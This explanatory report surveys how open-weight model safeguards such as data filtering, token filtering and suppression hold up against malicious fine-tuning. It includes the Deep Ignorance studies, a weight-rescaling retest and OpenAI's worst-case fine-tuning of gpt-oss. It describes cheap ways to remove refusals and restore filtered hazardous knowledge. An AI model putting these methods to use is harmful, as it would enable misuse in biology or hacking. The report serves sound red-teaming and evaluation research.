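The team should report how many updates the attack takes on each twin, as well as the ratio between them. Suppose an ordinary model reaches the chosen level of harmfulness after 10 updates and its safety-pretrained twin after 100. The safeguard has made the attack ten times longer, which might prevent a lot of accidental damage, but on a small model an attacker might still need only a few minutes and a few dollars.

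## Testing models whose pretraining data was filtered

Data filtering is meant to keep dangerous facts out of a model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals still has to teach it the subject. Safety pretraining like SafeLM's instead leaves the facts in and teaches the model to handle them safely. In published tests, filtered models have withstood much more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But undoing a filter still takes little compute, and an attacker who already has documents containing the missing facts can put them in the prompt.

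### How the *Deep Ignorance* team filtered its data

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text, so the unfiltered one serves as a control. Companies had already said that they filter pretraining data (OpenAI did so for gpt-oss), but according to the team, none had explained how or measured the effect.

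The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 biology papers that could be relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could select which of the remaining documents to remove. Even when the team used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

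The blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The team therefore compared two versions of the filter. The strong version removed everything the blocklist flagged, about 8% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained a lot of science. The weak version did the same in the main part but used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed only 5% of documents.

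Both filters lowered scores on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test. On the questions that are hard to guess, the score fell from about 43% to about 35%. In a version that scores each answer separately instead of showing all four together, the score fell from 36% to 24% with the strong filter and 27% with the weak one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, changed little, from 44.9% without filtering to 43.2% with the strong filter and 44.8% with the weak one.

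A filtered model might score badly on a biology test because it has seen fewer exam questions, not because it knows less biology. To check, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the biology test. The gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format can't explain it.

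These are weak models by current standards. The team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full biology test, on which Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model, and the experiment can't show how much such a model would learn despite the filter.

A filter can also remove only part of a harmful capability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced the model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%.

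### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The *Deep Ignorance* team attacked its models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers. The papers came from the collection used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so few attackers would have better material for raising the score. Half of the runs changed all the weights and half used LoRA.

The filtered models learned some biology but remained noticeably worse at it than the unfiltered model. A model protected by circuit breaking, the post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations, returned to about the unfiltered model's score after a small part of the attack. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also removed this protection, but it didn't affect the filtered models' biology scores. The team concludes that filtering resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as existing post-training defences. It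 didn't test TAR, the defence that simulates attacks during training, which it considered computationally demanding and delicate.

The attack ran for 10,000 steps. Among the previous studies the team reviewed, the longest attack on a language model's suppressed biology knowledge ran for 3,000 steps, and most were far shorter. But the researchers write that 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount". The attack used about 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the computer, code and skill to run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs $50, while the contract for all the project's pretraining was $476,000.

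Good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably need rarer expertise. In a test of an attacker with poorer data, fine-tuning on the 80,000 most relevant documents from the final part of the training data taught the models less than fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the specialist papers.

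In a plain-language account of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they are aiming for resistance, not robustness. They don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but they hope it will stop people who have little data. A developer who cites the study should make the same limited claim, because the 10,000-step result provides little evidence about a group that already owns a specialist library.

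The team also tried to strengthen the filter by having another model rewrite the biology papers with errors, some subtle and some absurd, and mixing the rewritten papers into the last part of pretraining. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack on multiple-choice questions but gave no convincing benefit overall, and it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at recognising what a right answer looks like.

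### When the answer is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions, written with the help of an AI model from the summaries of scientific papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question, while in the open-book version they also saw the summary that contained the answer.

The filtered models scored close to guessing on the closed-book questions and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book ones. This is a serious limitation of filtering now that people routinely connect models to search tools. The developer can't stop someone with the raw weights from connecting any tool or document collection.

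Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail to answer questions even when the prompt contained the answers, but fine-tuning removed this protection. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also contained the answers. The combined defences did resist some other attacks better than filtering alone, including prompts with worked examples and changes to the model's activations. A developer releasing open weights can therefore credit circuit breaking with stopping a casual user, but not someone willing to fine-tune.

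The open-book test always gave the model exactly the right passage. A real attacker would have to find that passage first, and a long project could require the model to combine facts from dozens of papers and discard those that don't apply. A filtered model might do worse at this than its unfiltered twin, but the study didn't test it. To test this, a red team should give both models the same search tools and a long task for which they must find the documents themselves. If they do equally well, the filter offers little protection against anyone who has those documents.

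The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. The researchers suggest that a company could keep sensitive biology information out of the model's weights and put it in a database that only trusted users can search. The model would then be able to draw on that information when helping a vaccine developer, but not an anonymous customer.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering seems to work much better against biological knowledge than against rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. Maini and colleagues' explanation was that a model has to see bad behaviour to learn how to respond to it. If that were true in general, a model that had never read about dangerous biology should have been easier to misuse.

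*Deep Ignorance* proposes that the explanation holds only for propensities. Scientific knowledge is different because it depends on precise facts from a small part of the training text. A filter can remove that part, but no realistic amount of filtering would remove every example of compliance or hostility.

The evidence for this is indirect. Fine-tuning on harmful examples left SafeLM about as harmful as an ordinary model, while the filtered biology models resisted fine-tuning for much longer, but the two sets of models differed in size, training and test. The AI Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests filtering on behaviour alone. It ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, removed the top 10%, and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing documents at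 random. The ranking methods may have been poor, though, and the experiment filtered fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

Some evidence shows, however, that filtering can change a model's propensities. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining data made Tice and colleagues' models choose harmful actions somewhat less often, but nobody has shown that such a change would persist after an attack.

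The hypothesis also leaves out skills. Hacking, for example, depends partly on facts about particular software and partly on general programming ability and persistence. A filter could remove the facts, but removing programming ability would make the model much less useful for ordinary work. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a result for biology applies to hacking, even if the developer used the same kind of filter for both.

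### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless article can contain a few dangerous sentences and a specialist paper contains plenty of ordinary science. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted French phrases. Preventing this by filtering whole pages would have meant discarding a lot of good English.

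They therefore filtered token by token, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They labelled medical tokens in a sample of text, using features that appeared in a larger model's activations when it read about medicine, then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data. In one version, called masking, the new model could read the medical tokens but was never trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, they replaced each medical token with a meaningless placeholder.

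For the same loss of medical ability, models trained with token filtering kept more of their ability in biology than models trained with document filtering. The effect also grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest models' medical answers were at least ten times less likely to be correct, while their answers to other questions did not get much worse.

To measure resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They used RMU, a common unlearning method, for comparison. For the largest models, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 13 times as many after removal. Document filtering was therefore only slightly better than unlearning in this experiment, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found over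 circuit breaking.

A model without medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it didn't refuse ordinary requests noticeably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing one medical field from another, so a developer would have trouble training one to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.

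When the researchers changed some labels at random, even a small increase in classifier errors made filtering considerably less effective. Setting the classifier to remove more text can compensate, because it then catches nearly all the medical content and still leaves enough text for a large model to learn other subjects. But this also made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

It's unclear whether the improvement with size would continue in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. The models in their experiments are far too small to test this.

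### Filtering proteins

Pretraining data filtering is also common in specialised biology models, which developers typically release with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2-type protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

As with medicine, the filter reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. In one test, models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein and were scored on how closely the ranking agreed with laboratory results (1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none). An unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. The score of a model trained with a slightly narrower filter, which removed only the viral proteins themselves, rose by 0.071. Both models' scores on other proteins rose by about 0.23.

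Filtering reduced the largest model's performance mostly on one virus family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. The researchers couldn't confirm any effect on several other families. A developer who reported only the average for viral proteins would therefore give a misleading impression of how well the filter covered each virus.

Fine-tuning that cost less than $80 undid the filter's effect. It also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with what they regained.

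Training on permitted data restored part of the capability that filtering had removed. When the team trained the largest filtered model to predict mutations using only non-viral proteins, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before this training. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. A skill learned on non-viral proteins can evidently carry over to viral ones, so a red team should include fine-tuning on closely related harmless data.

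Larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining budget to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller share. The larger protein models learned faster per step, but the filter had left them further behind, and this outweighed their faster learning. The two studies used different data and kinds of model. Maiwald and colleagues also gave every model the same number of pretraining tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither trend is a safe basis for predicting how much training it would take to attack a model a hundred times larger.

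### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering removes documents about a subject, but the model can still learn about it from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to suppress that learning as well. It removes the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the tokens, and then uses the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples.

After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on the negative examples, which makes that text less probable. This method, called gradient ascent, tends to damage general ability when applied to a finished model, but during pretraining the ordinary steps in between can repair much of that damage.

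Glarou and Jaggi compared this with document filtering alone, token filtering, and RMU applied to a filtered model. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to match an unfiltered model's error on such papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
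|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with each increase in model size, though Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model and pretrained each model only once. Suppression barely affected ordinary text prediction. In the largest model, performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, dropped slightly more than with filtering alone but less than with token filtering.

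Token filtering did less well in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments than in Rathi and Radford's. In the largest model, recovery took slightly more than twice as much training after token filtering as after document filtering, compared with nearly nine times as much going by Rathi and Radford's figures. Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter, which may explain part of the difference.

The comparison also depends on the test. The researchers continued the attack on their two largest models well past the point where they could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models still did worse than the models with document filtering alone, but by the end of the attack they did no worse than the token-filtered models. For an attacker who wants correct answers to medical questions, suppression may therefore be no more of an obstacle than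 token filtering, even though the table suggests a ninefold difference.

One of their side experiments shows that judging a safeguard by the released model can be misleading. Training software keeps a running record of recent updates to guide the next ones. When ordinary training and suppression shared that record, the released model was much worse at medicine than when each had its own. Almost all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. In a model with 224 million weights, the version with a shared record took 2.5 times as long to recover as a filtered model, while the version with separate records took 3.4 times as long.

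### Why the recovery costs are so far apart

The 2.09 million tokens needed to undo suppression look tiny beside the 305 million in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20.6 billion for the largest model, so the attack used

2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01% of pretraining.

The next table puts the studies side by side.

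| Study and safeguard | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Missing subject | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtering | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Weapons-related biology | 305 million | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, suppression | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
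| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | 315 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Up to 0.4% |

Model size and the amount of training explain part of the difference. A model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of training knows little medicine even without a filter, so its filtered copy needs to learn little to match it. Measured as a share of pretraining, the suppression figure is only about five times smaller than the length of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, instead of 146 times.

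Medicine is also a broader subject than the one *Deep Ignorance* filtered out, and it overlaps with the biology, chemistry and everyday health advice that a filter leaves behind. The subject *Deep Ignorance* removed is more technical, and a model is less likely to learn its details from other text.

The definition of success probably matters most. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when the model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that learned from educational web pages. The attacker trains on medical papers, so some of the improvement may come from learning their style rather than medicine. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are the length of a whole attack, not the point where a model crossed a set threshold, and the team judged the result with exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that broke each model fastest, while the *Deep Ignorance*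 team reports a single setting for the size of the updates.

All these safeguards cost little to remove. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Attacking the suppressed model would therefore take 6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which a high-end GPU could finish in under a minute. With filtering alone, the attack would take about two seconds. The *Deep Ignorance* attack needed about a thousand times as much computing as the attack on the suppressed model, but cost only about $50. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their budgets are small in absolute terms. A twentyfold improvement is a promising research result, but a developer couldn't use it to claim that a model of this size is expensive to attack.

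### Same answers, different speeds of learning

A model can recover slowly for reasons other than missing information, though many people assume that missing information is why filtered models do. The one-weight model of Rosati and colleagues, described earlier, is one example. Their second example uses two weights and shows that models that give identical answers can learn at very different speeds.

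The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model, which has weights a and b, answers a·b·x. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The slope of the loss is b(ab − 1) with respect to a and a(ab − 1) with respect to b. An update with a step size of 1 subtracts each slope from its weight. The table compares three versions of the model, all of which answer 0 for both inputs. The middle version is an extra illustration.

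| Starting weights (a, b) | Slope for a | Slope for b | Weights after one update | New value of ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | −0.1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

After one update, the first version gets every answer right, while the second has barely begun to learn. The third will never learn by this method because both slopes are zero. No amount of questioning before the attack could tell the three apart, and none of them contains any information about the correct answer.

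An attacker who has the weights can also turn a slow version into a fast one. Dividing a by 10 and multiplying b by 10 doesn't change the product ab, so the model's answers stay the same. But it turns (0, 0.1) into (0, 1), which learns in one step. Large language models also contain groups of weights that an attacker can rescale against each other without changing the output. A guarantee of slow recovery therefore has to hold for the fastest version an attacker could easily produce, not only for the one the developer released.

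This argument is about proof and doesn't show that real filtered models recover quickly. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still slow an attack, and they retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models to find out whether it does.

### The retest of *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues rescaled some weights in the unfiltered model and in the one with the strong filter, leaving both models' answers unchanged. They rescaled the filtered model to make it learn faster and the unfiltered one to make it learn more slowly. Then they fine-tuned each original and rescaled model three times on questions from WMDP-Bio, for 293 updates per run and with the questions in a different order each time. They held out 100 questions to test what the models had learned.

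| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and reduced the gap on the held-out questions from about 15 points to 6. Slowing down the unfiltered model made it look at least as resistant as the filtered one, although its pretraining data included all the biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* comes from how the weights happened to be scaled, and that filtering may add little or nothing.

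The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorization, so the held-out score is better evidence of what a model knows. The filtered model still scored six points lower on the held-out questions. With only 100 questions, that gap could be chance, but the true gap could also be twice as large. The three runs don't resolve this uncertainty because they all used the same 100 questions.

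The comparison was also uneven because only the filtered model had been sped up. If the same treatment also helped the unfiltered model, the gap might open again. To measure how much resistance filtering adds, a tester would have to search for the fastest version of both models.

The type of attack also limits the result. Rosati and colleagues used the simplest form of gradient descent, for which their theory predicts exactly how rescaling changes learning. Many fine-tuning programs adjust the update size separately for each weight, which could make rescaling more or less useful. The models also trained on multiple-choice questions, and a good model can answer about a third of these from the choices alone, so some of the improvement may be skill at guessing. The retest used 293 updates on short questions, which is very different from 10,000 steps on scientific papers, so it doesn't show that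 the longer attack would have succeeded sooner.

Even so, the result weakens the case for filtering. Before any attack, the strongly filtered model scored about 40% on the full test, and its unfiltered counterpart scored 53%. After rescaling and training on fewer than 1,200 practice questions, the filtered model scored 54% on the held-out questions, roughly matching the unfiltered model's original score, although the small sample makes the comparison imprecise. The same attack without rescaling reached only 45%, so a red team that stopped there would have overestimated how well the filter worked.

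Rescaling the weights slowed the standard attack on an unfiltered model. A developer could therefore release a filtered model whose weights happen to be scaled in a similar way, see it resist the attack, and wrongly credit the filter. An attacker could reverse the effect with almost no effort, because rescaling takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no data.

An outside team could run a better retest, because the *Deep Ignorance* models are public and Rosati and colleagues ran their experiments on a single GPU. The team should try several scalings of both the filtered model and its unfiltered twin, use common training methods, and train for thousands of steps on scientific text as well as exam questions. It should test on several hundred questions that are hard to guess, and score each answer separately. If the filtered model still lags at the scaling where it learns fastest,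 the lag is due to the filter, at least against an attacker with that data and budget.

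## A worked case: OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### The questions and the assumed attacker

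OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The researchers didn't fine-tune for self-improvement, because they thought the model was too far from High for a little more training to matter.

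OpenAI assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, knows machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing. Even $1 million would be roughly an eighth to a quarter of the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts at $4.2 million to $8.4 million in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. The assumed attacker still can't train a comparable model from scratch.

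METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes a case that these assumptions leave out. A biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the new weights, and someone else could then misuse them.

Wallace and colleagues tried to remove the model's refusals and raise its capability, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a difficult science exam. The team then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking tasks in a test environment. Few attackers could match the training system they used, which OpenAI also uses for its own reasoning models. They published only an outline of the method and kept the modified weights private.

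### Baselines and held-out tests

The main baseline was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The team used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

To judge how much risk gpt-oss added, the team also tested three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, using jailbreak prompts when they refused. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, which seems to be DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Scores from biologists with PhDs on the same questions provided a human expert baseline.

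OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about things that people in the field know but rarely write down.
- **Gryphon Free Response:** long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- **ProtocolQA:** 108 short-answer questions about errors in published laboratory protocols.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** 52 questions about errors in unpublished protocols that experts had used themselves, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

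For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 of them, mostly at school and university level, and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The team also tested the model on longer attacks, using five simulated networks. Since the model could browse the web, the team blocked sites with published solutions and any page that contained a challenge's answer.

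### Biology results

Papernotes' online summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* lists the scores that the paper shows in a chart. The table gives them in per cent, with OpenAI's expert baselines in the last row. Each version of gpt-oss adds something to the one above it.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
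| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Plus browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Plus biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Best other open-weight model | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | About 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

A red team that tested only the released model would have reported a score of 0% on Gryphon Free Response, because the model refused every question. With its refusals removed, the same model scored 62.5%, about three times the expert baseline. The questions in the other three tests sound harmless, so refusals hardly affected the results, and the released model scored within eight points of the final version on each.

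The biology training was the most expensive part of the attack but achieved the least, adding between 0.3 and 4.6 points once the model had stopped refusing requests and could use a browser. On ProtocolQA, the final version answered only about two more questions correctly than the released model. An attacker could therefore probably have come close to these scores with far less than a million dollars. Wallace and colleagues had expected no dramatic change, because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning before release. A model with less prior training might gain more.

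The published accounts disagree about whether the fine-tuned model beat o3 on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that it won by one point, but Zhang puts it 1.2 points behind, as the table does, and OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. The difference is too small to affect the decision. o3 did clearly better on the two protocol tests, and both models scored below the experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and manual red-teaming. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI compared them itself.

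### What halving the biology data showed

To limit what gpt-oss learned about dangerous biology, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o that removes hazardous text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether the halving had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way, so if the missing data mattered, o4-mini should have done better on biology after both models had the same training to remove refusals. The two scored about the same.

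This is weak evidence about filtering in general. Halving a dataset leaves most facts in it, because important facts appear in many places. If each document has a 50% chance of being removed, a fact that appears in n documents survives with probability 1 − (1/2)<sup>n</sup>. For a fact in five documents, that is 97%. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, used filters designed to remove nearly every relevant document.

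The two models may also differ in size, design and the rest of their training, and any of these differences could hide a small effect. The halving is the only difference in data that Wallace and colleagues name, so the comparison can't show what the weapons filter did. OpenAI would have needed a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter to find that out.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted that the filter had done much. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, he wrote that a good filter should have sharply lowered the model's virology scores, and this one apparently had not. He still gave a 40% chance that the filter had a big effect. A commenter on the post pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how much text it removed or how sophisticated the filter was.

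Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little from further pretraining on biology, since halving the data seemed to make no difference. But they didn't try putting the filtered documents back, which they list as a possible way to make the model more capable. Other teams have cheaply reversed the effects of filtering in smaller models, so this is a serious omission from a worst-case test.

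### Hacking results

On the professional challenges, training raised the score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that some runs succeeded when the models received hints, but according to the model card, none did.

Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early. A short course of hacking practice is unlikely to fix these, but a better base model or more general training might. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the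 same attack would do to a stronger model.

The team also tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four points.

An attacker can also keep trying. The earlier formula for repeated runs gives the chance of success after k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so Wallace and colleagues replaced k with k<sup>α</sup>, where an α below 1 means that extra attempts help less. For example, with a 10% chance per attempt, reaching a 75% chance overall takes 14 attempts if they are independent, but 174 if α is 0.5. From their own data, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but the defenders of a live system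 would probably notice them.

### How well the comparisons support the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also judged that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The tests support this second judgement better than they support the conclusion that gpt-oss fell short of High.

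Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. They didn't train the Chinese models on biology or give them the same tools, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This error makes the test a more cautious measure of the risk gpt-oss adds, because if DeepSeek R1 had also improved with training, gpt-oss would have added less than the scores suggest. Nobody knows how much less, but fine-tuning even one of the rivals would have given some idea.

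gpt-oss's advantage over other open models also varied by test. On TroubleshootingBench, it beat the best of them by 4.6 points as released and by 7.3 points after fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues consider both differences statistically significant. Mowshowitz thought one of the biology charts showed a potentially substantial jump. OpenAI stated that another open model came close on most evaluations, but gpt-oss could still be a real advance on one of them.

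Using o3 as the benchmark for acceptable risk is harder to defend. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 is too, and according to METR, o3 had already passed the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, so much of the case that o3 was below High depended on one test of 108 questions. Greenblatt thought there was a 35% chance that people would later judge o3 to have met the High threshold, and a 25% chance for gpt-oss. OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold.

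This benchmark would be of little use for a release today. Whatever assurance there was about o3's safety extends only to weaker models, and the leading open-weight models are now much stronger. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 did about as well in AISI's 32-step simulated network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model released after gpt-oss. A developer could still compare its model with o3 to show how far open models have advanced since 2025, but it would have to measure the danger directly.

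The attacks could also have been stronger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their tools were simple. Better tools might have helped, especially on the long hacking tasks. The paper describes one biology training run, and the error bars don't show how much results might vary between runs. The team also tested a near-final version of the model, which they considered similar in capability to the released one.

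The study reports what one large budget achieved, not a recovery cost. OpenAI left estimates of the cost for later.

### Outside review and criticism

METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI gave them an early draft, private details of the training data and an hour to question its researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

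An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. It also added training data closer to that test and created TroubleshootingBench, an evaluation the models could not have seen. OpenAI rejected a proposal to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds, arguing that no other test gave the same information. It also declined to rerun every evaluation with a method that picks the best of several answers, because it expected little improvement.

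METR's most important unresolved request was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement based on test results, likely threats and available safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on a given test, but not that it scored below the threshold.

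The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

Greenblatt was fairly satisfied with the evaluations but didn't think they ruled out High. He thought they showed that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but not how dangerous models at that level are overall. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but he expected it to save more lives in the longer term. Both estimates are his own judgement, not results of the tests. He tentatively supported the release because of the lives he expected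 it to save and because he thought it would help safety research.

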